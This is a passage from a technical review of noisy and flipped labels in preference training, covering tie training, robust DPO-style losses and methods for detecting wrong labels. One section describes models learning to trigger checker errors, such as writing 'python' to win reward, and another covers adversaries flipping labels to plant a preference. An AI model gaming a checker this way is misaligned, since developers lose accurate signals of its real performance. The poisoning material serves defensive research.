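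Training time probably explains much of the difference. Rad and colleagues' models were still improving when training ended, whereas Plesner and colleagues' models had largely levelled off. In Rad and colleagues' theory, training with any positive J eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with a perfect checker, and errors only slow it down. But if training penalizes the model for moving away from the reference model, the final accuracy also depends on J. Preference training normally includes such a penalty, so a weaker signal there permanently reduces how much the model changes.

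The effect of label noise also depends on how the errors are grouped. Plesner and colleagues got their flat curve by reversing all the marks in a group at once. A reversed group pushes the model in the opposite direction to a correct one, so the average push keeps its direction but is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the fraction of groups reversed. At a 10% noise rate, this lowered the best score by about one point. Reversing the marks of individual answers at the same rate lowered it by nearly four points, and reversing individual test results by nearly five, although most of these settings had only two runs. The researchers also drew new errors each time a problem recurred, whereas a flipped label in a preference dataset stays flipped, so further passes through the data don't average it out.

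#### Errors that a model can learn to cause

The worst outcomes come from errors that a model can trigger. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker for arithmetic problems wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The model's accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this damage, because using it brought too little reward.

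An error rate measured before training may not reveal this danger, because a model that rarely writes the trigger at first may learn to write it every time. A reward model trained on preference labels has the same weakness if its errors correlate with something a chatbot can easily produce, such as length or an emotional tone.

#### Disputed results

Some results do not fit the theory. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on a well-known mathematics test rose by 21 points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse. One explanation is that a detail of the training algorithm strengthens a model's existing tendencies, and Qwen's suit the test. Another is that the test was in Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could complete 55% of them, while a Llama model could complete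 4%. A third group of researchers found gains in other models too and attributes them to the strength of the model. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

Lv and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72% on the same test with 40% of its rewards flipped, close to the 76% it reached without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although J is still 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning. In the synthesis, 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model, so some of the reported tolerance for errors may be particular to Qwen.

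Gupta and Joshi resolve one apparent contradiction. Zhu and Kang concluded that noisy data is destructive, but their noise consisted of wrong reference answers that the model tends to give anyway. Training on those answers reinforces the model's existing mistakes, while randomly flipped labels partly cancel each other out.

### What injected flips leave out

Real disagreement often follows a pattern, such as a preference for longer responses, so it is more like the errors that Zhu and Kang studied than like random flipping. Gao and colleagues found that the kind of noise made no difference, but the three kinds they compared were all unrelated to length, format or who gave the label. Their result is not evidence that an annotator's consistent bias does as little harm as random mistakes.

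Experiments that add flips to human labels also start from data that is already noisy. If a share a of the labels is wrong and the researcher reverses a random share b, the combined flip rate is

a + b − 2ab

Reversing 20% of labels in a dataset where 25% are already wrong leaves 35% wrong, because some of the reversals correct earlier errors. The "clean" baseline has already lost part of its margin to the original errors, so the measured drop understates the full effect of the noise.

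All these experiments also have to treat one answer as correct. If people hold different values and a researcher treats the majority's choice as correct, a model that always follows the majority gets a perfect score, even if 40% of people sincerely wanted the other response in every comparison.

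## Can contradictory labels be used to remove an unwanted preference?

A developer can use contradictory labels to remove a preference by putting them on pairs that differ only in something that shouldn't matter. Suppose the accurate responses in a dataset tend to be long, and a reward model has learned to reward length. The developer could add a pair of equally good responses, one longer than the other, to the training data twice, once with each response marked as chosen. The two labels conflict only on length, so training on them weakens the preference for length.

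*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., ICML 2026) calls this tie training. A developer can give each tie both labels or a single label chosen at random, because the average effect over many ties is the same. The developer adds the ties to the dataset as ordinary preference pairs and leaves the training loss unchanged.

### Why opposite labels favour a margin of zero

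When a pair has both labels, the average loss per label is

loss = −½ ln σ(margin) − ½ ln σ(−margin)

This is the loss for a 50% soft label. It is lowest, at 0.69, when the margin is zero, and it rises in either direction, to 0.81 at a margin of 1 and 1.13 at a margin of 2.

If a response's score is a weighted sum of its features, any feature that has the same value in both responses cancels out of the margin between their scores. Training on two equally accurate responses therefore leaves the weight on accuracy unchanged and can change only the weights on features that differ between them.

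Tie training produces the same loss as the half votes that Christiano and colleagues used for declared ties. Its new contribution is to use such pairs deliberately to remove a preference.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants accurate responses, and every label marks the more accurate response as chosen. The reward model can't observe accuracy directly, so it relies on two clues, sounder reasoning and greater length. Each clue favours the more accurate response in 80% of pairs, independently of the other. Each adds its weight to the score of the response it favours.

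With unlimited data, the loss is lowest when both weights equal ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39. Length counts as much as reasoning, even though no label is wrong and nobody asked for longer responses. The developer now adds ties in which both responses have the same reasoning but one is padded. The table gives the weights that minimise the loss on the combined data. The last column gives the probability that the reward model assigns to a short, well-reasoned response over a longer, less sound one.

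| Ties as a share of all pairs | Weight on reasoning | Weight on length | Probability for the short, sound response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.39 | 1.39 | 50% |
| 30% | 1.26 | 0.76 | 62% |
| 50% | 1.27 | 0.49 | 69% |
| 80% | 1.33 | 0.17 | 76% |

Reasoning keeps more than 90% of its weight throughout. A dataset of only ties would reduce the weight on length to zero, but the reward model would learn nothing about reasoning, so the developer still needs ordinary pairs.

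Adding ties does not reduce accuracy on the original kind of data. The two clues conflict in 32% of pairs, and each is right in half of those, so the reward model picks the better response 80% of the time with or without ties. If the correlation changed so that the longer response was the more accurate one in only 20% of pairs, the reward model trained without ties would be right half the time, while any reward model trained with ties would still be right 80% of the time.

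### What the theorems prove

Moya and colleagues call a feature causal if it determines how good a response is, and spurious if it merely correlates with quality in the training data. Their first theorem shows two ways ordinary preference training puts weight on a spurious feature. The chosen responses may have more of the feature on average, or the feature may correlate with a causal one and receive some of its weight. Both are properties of the data, so collecting more of the same data doesn't help.

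A second theorem divides the model's shortfall on new data into two parts. One comes from having a limited number of labels and shrinks as the dataset grows. The other comes from a change in correlations between training and use, because weight on a spurious feature does harm only when the correlation no longer holds. Collecting more labels does not remove this second part.

According to the third theorem, ties reduce the weight on spurious features. In the simplest case, the weight that remains, as a fraction of the original, is at most

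αv / (αv + (1 − α)t)

where α is the share of ordinary pairs, v measures how much the spurious features differ within ordinary pairs, and t measures how much they differ within ties. If ties make up 30% of the data and t is five times v, at most 32% of the weight remains.

These results assume that the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, that training keeps the margins well below 1, and that changing a spurious feature while leaving the causal ones alone does not change what people prefer. The theorem about ties also needs a stability condition, which rules out cases where ties indirectly increase reliance on spurious features because those features correlate with causal ones. The worked example has margins of up to 2.8, so it falls outside the theorems, but it is simple enough to solve exactly.

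The first theorem allows exceptions, which the paper treats as rare coincidences. One exception is the textbook case, in which labels follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly and scores depend only on causal features the reward model can observe. The true weights then minimise the loss, and with unlimited data the spurious features get no weight. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026) therefore overstate the problem in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* when they write that preference training makes AI systems care about "every feature of actions that correlates with true value". Still, reward models usually detect quality imperfectly, as in the example, so they probably often give spurious features some weight.

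In DPO, the margin measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference model. Ties can therefore stop training from adding a preference for long responses, but they don't train away one that the reference model already had.

### Choosing hotels by their street numbers

Moya and colleagues tested tie training on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. They generated hotel descriptions and used DPO to train the model to pick the better of two hotels for a particular traveller. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Seven other details, including the street number, the size of the lobby and the number of employees, had no effect on quality but correlated with it almost perfectly in the 5,000 training pairs.

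The ties made up 30% of the training data. Each was a pair of hotels of nearly equal quality, labeled at random. In informative ties, one hotel had the most attractive value for every irrelevant detail and the other had the least attractive. In uninformative ties, the irrelevant details varied with quality, so they differed little between the two hotels.

| Training data | Familiar correlation | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
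|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With uninformative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Informative ties raised accuracy by more than 22 points when the correlation was reversed, without lowering accuracy on familiar data. The model probably still relied somewhat on irrelevant details, because its accuracy differed across the three tests, and a model that ignored those details should do about equally well on all of them. Training with 10% ties produced about half the gain of training with 50%.

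The models trained with ties also saw more data, which could explain some of their advantage. However, the two kinds of tie came in equal numbers, and the models trained with informative ties did ten points better in the reversed test.

An experiment with a small neural network makes extra data an even less likely explanation. The researchers mixed causal and spurious features together so that the network never saw them separately, then trained it on between 2,000 and 128,000 pairs. With ordinary pairs alone, its accuracy on reversed correlations stayed at about 25%, worse than guessing, no matter how much data it had. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy reached about 70% once there were 32,000 pairs. Ties made little visible difference in the smallest datasets, where the main problem was still too few labels.

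### Some ties teach more than others

A tie has no effect if the model already gives both responses the same score. The average pull on the margin of a two-way pair is ½ tanh(margin / 2), which is zero at a margin of zero, 0.23 at a margin of 1, and never more than 0.5. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, use this to choose ties. They train a model on ordinary pairs alone, use it to score a pool of candidate ties, and keep those with the largest margins in either direction, where the model most strongly prefers one of two equally good responses.

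The team also derived a more exact method, which estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features but takes far more computation. In the experiments, ranking ties by margin did about as well. The team proved that, among methods that use only margins, this ranking gives the largest expected reduction if the differences within ties follow a bell curve and the ties have a small total weight in training.

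The researchers tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a new version of the hotel task and with a task built from real text. The second task used pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, in which one response was safe and the other wasn't. The safe response was always the preferred one. They inserted up to eight blue diamond emojis into each response, usually more into the safe one, and made ties by deleting every emoji from a copy of the safe response. The table gives accuracy after the correlation was reversed.

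| Task | 500 ties chosen at random | 500 ties with the largest margins |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

High accuracy on data with reversed correlations can be misleading, because a model that had learned to dislike emojis would also score well. Moya, Matlia and colleagues therefore also tested models on data where the spurious features carried no information. In their simplest setting, a model that scores responses with a weighted sum, accuracy on this test was 71% without ties, 77% with 100 random ties and 80% with the 100 ties that had the largest margins. Adding the full pool of 500 ties lowered accuracy on familiar data from 86% to 84%. Some loss is expected, since the spurious features do help predict the winner in familiar data.

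Selecting by margin is safe in these experiments because the researchers built the ties themselves and knew that both responses were equally good. It would be riskier with ties that annotators had declared. A large margin there might mean that the reward model had detected a real difference that the annotator missed, and the method would select those pairs.

### How would a developer find real ties?

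Thornley and colleagues suggest letting annotators mark two responses as about equally good, and using the pairs that some companies now throw away. A developer could also ask a language model to change a response in many ways without making it better or worse, then have people or AI judges check the result. The two responses needn't be exactly equal. In the experiments with weighted sums, ties still worked when the causal features differed slightly, as long as the spurious features differed much more.

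One commenter on the post said that weakening a correlation by changing the data seemed like cheating. The authors replied that ties are an unusually easy way to change the data, because a developer doesn't have to identify the spurious feature. If a varied set of ties happens to differ in emojis, flattery and sentence length, training reduces the weight on all of them. This is the strongest argument for using ties instead of building pairs where the better response is shorter, which works only for features that a developer can name. Too many such pairs could also make the weight on length negative, whereas ties stop having any effect when the weight reaches zero.

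The more serious doubt was that judges can be fooled too. If annotators reward responses that merely look good, they will also declare ties between responses that look equally good, and training on those ties won't reduce the preference for appearances. This objection was conceded. Tie training is meant for models that learn the wrong lesson from correct labels, and it doesn't correct wrong labels.

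One commenter proposed a partial remedy, and the authors agreed. A developer could use slow, careful judgments to find ties and quick judgments for the ordinary pairs. The ties would weaken the model's preference for whatever impresses a hasty judge but not a careful one. They couldn't remove a preference for something that fools both. The commenter still wanted to see a real test before drawing conclusions.

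Thornley and colleagues defend labeling near-ties at random instead of picking the slightly better response in each. Picking takes more work, they argue, and is the kind of judgment that spurious features are most likely to distort. If an annotator who can barely tell two responses apart tends to choose the longer one, the new labels will strengthen the preference for length, which random labels can't do on average.

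All the tests so far used artificial correlations and small models. The researchers acknowledge this and plan to try larger models and real problems such as flattery and excessive length. For now, there is good evidence that ties work when a developer can construct them reliably, but little about ties that annotators find in ordinary data.

### When people split evenly over a value

None of this research deals with disputed values, but the same loss applies to them, so the following is an inference. Suppose half the annotators sincerely prefer the blunt response for the man whose father has cancer, and the other half sincerely prefer the tactful one. Their labels affect training in the same way as random labels on a tied pair. The reward model learns a margin of zero between the two responses, although no annotator was indifferent, and the chatbot stays as blunt or as tactful as the reference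 model.

The even split can also weaken the same preference where people agree. For example, 90% of annotators might prefer bluntness about a kidney stone while annotators split evenly about cancer, in a dataset with equal numbers of both kinds of pair. A reward model with a single weight for bluntness would fit the overall share of 70% and learn a margin of 0.85 in both cases. The kidney stone labels alone would have produced a margin of 2.2, and the cancer labels a margin of zero. A reward model that distinguishes the two situations could learn both margins correctly, but only if the data contains enough pairs of each kind.

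How a developer collects ties therefore matters greatly. An annotator who rates two responses equally good is reporting indifference, but when four annotators split two against two, all four may care about the choice. MultiPref contains pairs with strong preferences on both sides. A developer who treated split votes as ties would include these pairs and train the model to be indifferent to the values behind those preferences.

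## Which training losses withstand flipped labels?

No loss tested so far withstands every pattern of flipped labels, but changing the loss can still help a developer who cannot collect better labels. Some losses correct for a flip rate that the developer supplies, and can restore the margin that random flips remove. Others give less weight to labels to which the model assigns low probability. These need no flip rate, but they can make a preference look stronger than it is.

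In the earlier example of the man whose father has cancer, suppose 90% of annotators would choose the tactful response. With a flip rate of 20%, only 74% of the labels favour it, and plain training learns a margin of 1.05 instead of the 2.20 it would learn without flips.

### Smoothing makes the margin smaller

Conservative DPO, or cDPO, treats every label as slightly doubtful. Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed it in 2023. If the margin is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, the loss is

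loss = −(1 − ε) ln σ(margin) − ε ln σ(−margin)

With ε set to 0.2, every label becomes an 80% soft label for the response it favours. Researchers call this label smoothing. The flips have already moved the labels towards an even split, and smoothing moves them further:

0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.644

The learned margin is ln(0.644 / 0.356), or 0.59. Smoothing therefore repeats the shrinkage instead of undoing it.

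Label smoothing is more useful against memorisation. With ε = 0.2, the loss on a comparison with only one label raises the margin until it reaches ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39, and lowers it if it goes higher, so even a model that learns each label separately never becomes certain of a flipped one. The developer must choose ε, but a poor choice does limited harm because any value below one half leaves the same response ahead.

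### Subtracting the expected flips

Chowdhury and colleagues replace the addition with a subtraction. Their robust DPO, or rDPO, uses

loss = [−(1 − ε) ln σ(margin) + ε ln σ(−margin)] / (1 − 2ε)

With ε at 0.2, each label counts as 4/3 of a label for the response it favours and minus 1/3 of a label for the other. A hundred labels on the medical pair, 74 for tact and 26 for bluntness, then give

tact: 74 × 4/3 − 26 × 1/3 = 90

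bluntness: 26 × 4/3 − 74 × 1/3 = 10

The margin returns to 2.20. Chowdhury and colleagues prove more generally that the rDPO loss on a pair, averaged over random flips, equals the DPO loss on its correct label, whatever the model has learned so far.

On a single pair, the corrected loss varies around the right value with a standard deviation of √(ε(1 − ε)) × |margin| / (1 − 2ε). At a flip rate of 20% and a margin of 2.20, this is about 1.5, while the loss on the correct label is only 0.1, so it takes many labels to average out this variation. The bound that Chowdhury and colleagues prove on the error in the learned parameters accordingly grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), which is 1.7 at a flip rate of 20% and 5 at 40%. The bound shrinks with more labels if scores are weighted sums of fixed features and the reference model's responses are varied enough. For a full neural network, part of it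 remains however many labels are added.

The proof also assumes that the flip rate is known. In practice, the team suggests trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. The table shows what rDPO learns on the medical pair if the developer enters values other than the real flip rate of 20%.

| Flip rate entered | Corrected share for tact | Learned margin |
|---|---|---|
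| 0% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 20% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 25% | 98% | 3.89 |
| 30% | 110% | no limit |

If the assumed flip rate is too low, some of the shrinkage remains. Setting it too high is worse, because once the corrected share of labels against bluntness passes 100%, the share favoring bluntness becomes negative and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

Correcting for the average flip rate can give the wrong margins when some labels are noisier than others, even if the average is accurate. In the earlier example, annotators cared equally about honesty and layout, but 35% of the honesty labels and 5% of the layout labels were flipped. Correcting for the 20% average raises the honesty margin from 0.49 to 0.85, still far below the true 2.20. The corrected share for layout is 110%, so the layout margin grows without limit and the imbalance between the two margins gets worse.

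Memorisation is a further danger. rDPO adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to a label's ordinary pull, which is a third at a flip rate of 20% and 2 at 40%. This addition stays the same however large the margin becomes. Flipped labels get it too, as Chowdhury and colleagues point out, but correct labels outnumber them, so the average pull is in the right direction. If a pair has only one label and the model can learn it separately from other pairs, no averaging takes place, and the loss puts no limit on the margin.

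Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, put the flip rate inside the logarithm:

loss = −ln[(1 − ε) σ(margin) + ε σ(−margin)]

The expression in brackets is the probability of the recorded label, allowing for flips. It matches the observed 74% when the margin is 2.20, so this loss also restores the margin. Xu and colleagues prove that the loss has its minimum in the right place. Its average value does differ from that of DPO on correct labels, as Chowdhury and colleagues had objected when they considered the same loss, but this does little harm because the minimum is still correct. The pull of a very implausible label also fades towards zero under this loss, but not under rDPO.

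Their method, flipping-aware DPO (FA-DPO), lets ε differ from pair to pair. A small second model estimates ε from the lengths of the responses, their probability under the language model, and the margin between them. Xu and colleagues prove that the learned preferences will be right if the flip estimates are right, and that the flip estimates converge quickly if the preferences are right. The proofs do not show that training will succeed if both start out wrong.

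### Losses that discount implausible labels

Plain DPO gives the most weight to the labels to which the model assigns the lowest probability, including flipped ones. Three other losses change this weighting without requiring an estimate of the flip rate.

Identity preference optimization, or IPO, gives every pair the same modest target:

loss = (margin − ½)²

With IPO, the margin settles over many labels at the share of labels for a response minus one half. On the medical pair, that is 0.40 without flips and 0.24 with them. IPO limits the size of the margin more than it limits the pull of any one label, which keeps growing as the label becomes less plausible. Random flips multiply every margin by exactly 1 − 2ε, whether the preference is weak or strong, so a developer who knew the flip rate could undo the effect on behaviour by multiplying β by the same factor. IPO also doesn't rely on the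 Bradley-Terry model. Chowdhury and colleagues note that their subtraction would work for IPO as well.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, introduced Dr. DPO, short for distributionally robustifying DPO:

loss = −β′ ln(average of σ(margin)^(1/β′))

The average runs over the pairs in the dataset. In effect, the loss multiplies each label's usual pull on the model by a weight that rises with the probability the model gives that label. At the default setting, β′ = 1, a label with a 10% probability pulls as hard as one with a 90% probability, whereas under DPO it would pull nine times as hard.

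At that setting, uniform random flips do not change which model is best. If A is the average probability that a model gives to the correct labels, flips change it to ε + (1 − 2ε)A, which rises whenever A does. But the best model no longer has a margin of 2.20 on the medical pair, because the average keeps rising as the model becomes more certain of the majority response. With β′ = 2, the margin is finite but twice what the labels justify. It is 4.39 without flips and 2.09 with them, and the 2.09 is close to the correct 2.20 only by coincidence.

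Wu and colleagues describe the method as preparing for the worst case and prove an upper bound on the loss over a reweighted dataset. But their formula gives more weight to pairs that the model already fits well, so the bound doesn't show that training on flipped labels recovers people's true preferences.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, let the pull fall off more gently. In their loss, the pull of a label is

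pull = 4α/(1 + α)² × σ(−margin) × (1 + ασ(margin))

which amounts to adding α × σ(−margin) to the DPO loss and rescaling the result. The setting α is at least 1, and higher values discount implausible labels more. At α = 10, the pull peaks when the model is nearly undecided and falls to a third of that peak on a label it finds wholly implausible.

Liang and colleagues alternate this training with a step that sets aside the pairs with the highest loss. Their analysis, which assumes uniform random flips, explains why plain DPO is a poor basis for such filtering. If 30% of labels are flipped and 60% of people prefer the correct response, DPO is guaranteed to give a flipped label a higher loss than a correct one only when the model's predictions are within four percentage points of their final values. With filtering, their models' win rate fell by at most 4% when 40% of the labels were flipped.

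The table shows the results of applying each formula to many labels on the medical pair, using the same settings with and without flips. The true margin is 2.20.

| Loss | Setting | No flips | 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| cDPO | ε = 0.2 | 1.05 | 0.59 |
| rDPO | ε = 0.2 | no limit | 2.20 |
| Flip rate inside the logarithm | ε = 0.2 | no limit | 2.20 |
| IPO | none | 0.40 | 0.24 |
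| Dr. DPO | β′ = 1 | no limit | no limit |
| ROPO, without filtering | α = 10 | 4.48 | 3.02 |

Real training stops long before a margin becomes infinite, so "no limit" means that the strength of the preference depends on when training stops rather than on the labels.

### Weighting individual tokens

A rejected response can contain sound reasoning, and a chosen one can contain mistakes. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, therefore assign weights to tokens instead of whole pairs. In DPO, the margin is a sum of contributions from the tokens of both responses. PORT matches the tokens by position and multiplies each matched contribution by

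weight = γ × exp(−ρ × (rank of rejected token − rank of chosen token))

A token's rank, from 0 to 1, is the position of its probability among those of all tokens in the current batch. The weight is low when the model gives the rejected token a much higher probability than the chosen one. With the experiments' settings, γ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.3, weights can range only from 1.1 to 2.0. Because every weight exceeds 1, PORT also acts partly like a higher β, which could explain some of its results.

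These weights are substitutes for ideal ones that would take a lot of computation to calculate during training. The ideal weight is lower when the pair's label is more likely to be flipped and when the token has a larger effect on the model's parameters. Across 8,752 tokens, the difference in rank had a correlation of 0.45 with the combination of these two factors, so it accounted for about a fifth of the variation.

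Zhu and colleagues prove that a mild version of the ideal weighting reduces the bias from flipped labels, under a condition that depends on the type of noise. When annotators are hesitant, the labels must be less certain than the model's predictions. When flips are uniformly random, the flip rate must exceed the average probability that the model gives to the wrong response. That probability is about one half at the start of training, so a flip rate below 50% meets the condition only later, once the model separates most pairs correctly.

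### What the comparisons found

The first tests of rDPO, in 2024, closely matched its assumptions. GPT-2-large, a small early language model, continued film reviews, and a program that measures sentiment marked the more positive continuation as correct. Chowdhury and colleagues then flipped 40% of the labels at random. rDPO scored 0.99, the same as training on correct labels, compared with 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for cDPO (DPO with smoothing) and 0.82 for IPO. When the team trained a separate reward model and used reinforcement learning, the plain loss scored 0.78, smoothing 0.87 and the unbiased correction 0.94, so smoothing helped here even though it had lowered DPO's score.

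They also trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data without adding flips. An assumed flip rate of 10% worked best among the values they tried, which ranged from 10 to 40%. With Llama-2-7B, rDPO improved the win rate by 51% over the starting model, DPO by 46% and cDPO by 39%. The 10% setting is well below the 25% of labels that Wang and colleagues' reward models contradicted. This may be because many of those labels are sincere minority choices or ties, but it could also be because overcorrecting is riskier than undercorrecting.

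Wu and colleagues randomly flipped labels in the same Anthropic data and trained Pythia-2.8B, another small model. Xu and colleagues later made flips depend on the content of each pair, using Pythia-1B and UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by an AI judge. The table shows the share of test pairs on which the trained model favoured the correct response. The two halves of the table use different data, so only comparisons within each half are meaningful.

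| Loss | Random flips: 0% | 20% | 40% | Content-dependent flips: 0% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6% | 61.3% | 55.2% | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| cDPO | 63.5% | 61.5% | 55.3% | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% |
| rDPO | 64.4% | 62.5% | 57.1% | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2% | 64.2% | 58.8% | – | – | – |
| ROPO | – | – | – | 70.8% | 58.9% | 54.1% |
| FA-DPO | – | – | – | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

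Smoothing made almost no difference to accuracy under random flips. rDPO helped a little at every rate of random flips, but it scored lower than plain DPO when 40% of labels had content-dependent flips. It also scored slightly lower than DPO when Xu and colleagues repeated that test with Llama-3.1-8B.

FA-DPO barely lost accuracy, but the flips in the test were easy to predict. Its flip estimator used only the lengths of the responses, yet its estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the true flip probabilities. A model can learn to reverse flips that follow such a simple rule, but errors by real annotators may be harder to predict.

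Win rates in the Dr. DPO experiments are harder to interpret. GPT-4 preferred the model's response over the dataset's chosen response 57% of the time without added flips and 62% of the time with 40% of labels flipped. The flips probably didn't improve the model, especially since its accuracy fell, so differences of a few points in win rate probably mean little.

Zhu and colleagues ran a broader comparison on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general requests, with 30% of the labels flipped at random. With Llama-2-7B, the win rate was 57% for DPO and IPO, 61% for cDPO, 62% for rDPO and Dr. DPO, and 68% for PORT. With Qwen3-4B, it was 50% for rDPO, 53% for Dr. DPO, and 54% for both PORT and SamS, a method that selects which pairs to train on. PORT's advantage over DPO grew from 9 points to more than 12 when the researchers raised the flip rate in Anthropic's data from 20% to 40%.

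Across these papers, correcting or discounting labels usually helps when flips are random. The evidence about which loss is best is weaker, because in almost every comparison the researchers' own new method comes first.

### When an adversary chooses the flips

Someone with access to a dataset could deliberately reverse labels to give a model a preference they choose. Targeted flips can do far more damage than the same number of random ones. Reversing a label always changes its pull by one unit. For example, a correct label that pulls up with a strength of 0.2 pulls down with a strength of 0.8 once flipped. Random flips affect all kinds of pairs alike, so they mainly weaken every preference. An adversary can make the changes add up in one direction and create a preference that the original labels did not contain.

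*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) describes a defence in which the developer chooses K, the largest number of flips to guard against. The developer then removes the K pairs that could influence training most if someone flipped their labels, without trying to identify which labels were actually flipped. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

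If at most K labels are flipped, whichever they are, the defence guarantees that the trained model stays within a calculable distance of the one DPO would have produced from the full set of correct labels. Part of that distance comes from discarding correct labels. The rest comes from flipped labels that remain, and is at most K/(N − K) times the largest influence any remaining pair can have, where N is the size of the dataset. If K is 30% of the data, that factor is 0.43.

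The guarantee assumes that scores are weighted sums of fixed features and that training doesn't move the model too far from its starting point. It doesn't hold if more than K labels are flipped. It limits the damage but doesn't ensure that the defence will beat plain DPO.

The main test used 160,000 pairs from SHP, a Reddit dataset, and a simple model with 384 features. Yang and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels, at random or in one of two deliberate attacks. The table shows how far each result diverged from DPO trained on correct labels, so lower is better. The "penalty" discourages the model from moving away from its starting parameters.

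| Method | No flips | Random flips | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | about 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Removing pairs | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Removing pairs, with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

rDPO was the best method against random flips and the worst against attack B, even though it had the true flip rate. Its correction assumes that flips are equally common everywhere. Where an adversary concentrates them, most of the labels can be wrong, and at a flip rate of 30% rDPO multiplies that false majority's lead by 2.5. Dr. DPO probably fails for a related reason. Once a model starts to learn the adversary's preference, the labels it finds implausible are the correct ones.

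Removing pairs nearly eliminated the damage from attack A, where it caught every flipped label. Against attack B it caught only 42% of them and did worse than no defence until the researchers added the penalty. WDPO, a method designed to handle differences between the people who supply the data and those who use the model, had the lowest divergence under attack B, at 0.103. But its divergence was almost as high, at 0.096, with no flipped labels, so it may simply learn less from labels in general.

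The penalty can also make results worse when the threat is small. In tests on three datasets with attack B limited to 5% of the labels, every method with the penalty ended further from the clean result than undefended DPO did. Yang and colleagues have only preliminary results for neural networks, so it is uncertain how well the defence would protect a real chatbot.

### Counting a minority as mistakes

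The flip model behind these methods assumes that each pair has one correct label and that any other label is a mistake. In principle, rDPO can preserve a minority preference if the developer enters only the rate of real mistakes, as in the medical example, which kept the 10% who preferred bluntness. But the labels don't reveal that rate, and a developer who believes every pair has one correct answer will count the whole minority as flips.

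Suppose 70 people sincerely prefer the tactful response, 30 sincerely prefer the blunt one, and nobody makes a slip. The correct margin is 0.85. With ε set to 0.3, each label counts as 1.75 labels for the response it favours and minus 0.75 for the other:

tact: 70 × 1.75 − 30 × 0.75 = 100

bluntness: 30 × 1.75 − 70 × 0.75 = 0

The correction removes the minority preference completely, while smaller values of ε remove only part of it. The table shows this for an ideal model with β = 1 that starts out writing both responses equally often.

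| Flip rate entered | Learned margin | Tactful responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.85 | 70% |
| 10% | 1.10 | 75% |
| 20% | 1.61 | 83% |
| 30% | no limit | 100% |

Dr. DPO at its default setting reaches the same end point without using a flip rate, because it pushes the model towards certainty about whichever response has more labels. Smoothing has the opposite effect. With ε at 0.3, it overstates the minority by reducing the margin to 0.32 and the share of tactful responses to 58%.

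Choosing ε by accuracy on held-out labels, as Chowdhury and colleagues did with Anthropic's data, would not reveal the problem. A model that scores the tactful response higher matches 70% of the labels on this pair, whether its margin is 0.85 or 10.

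## Can flipped labels be found and corrected?

A developer can find many flipped labels, but no method yet distinguishes a mistake from a sincere minority preference. Removing suspect pairs usually helps. Reversing their labels has helped in some experiments and done serious damage in others.

The surest check is to collect more labels on each pair, but this is expensive. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that when labelers are evenly divided on a pair, it takes 97 labels to measure the split to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence. Developers therefore look for cheaper signals.

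### Signals that a label may be wrong

One way to find flipped labels is to check the reward gap, which is a reward model's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. In one HH-RLHF pair, a user asks how to study for a test efficiently. The chosen response is "That's a tough one", and the rejected one is a paragraph of sensible advice. The average gap for this pair across ten reward models was −5.86, and the label is almost certainly a mistake.

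The group that trained those ten models also sorted the training pairs by gap and trained a new reward model on each tenth of the data (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*). The models trained on the two lowest tenths ranked new pairs worse than chance, so those labels conflict with the general pattern, although some may be sincere minority choices. The team also converted each gap into a soft label, σ(average gap). The study pair gets 0.003, which practically reverses its label, and a pair with a gap near zero gets about 0.5, which treats it as a tie.

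Lin and colleagues discard pairs whose gap is small, whether positive or negative. They had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each. Among the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times on fewer than 40%, and it agreed with the dataset's labels less than half the time. Among the fifth with the largest gaps, it agreed 83% of the time. This filter is good at removing near-ties, but it would keep the study pair, whose gap is large and negative.

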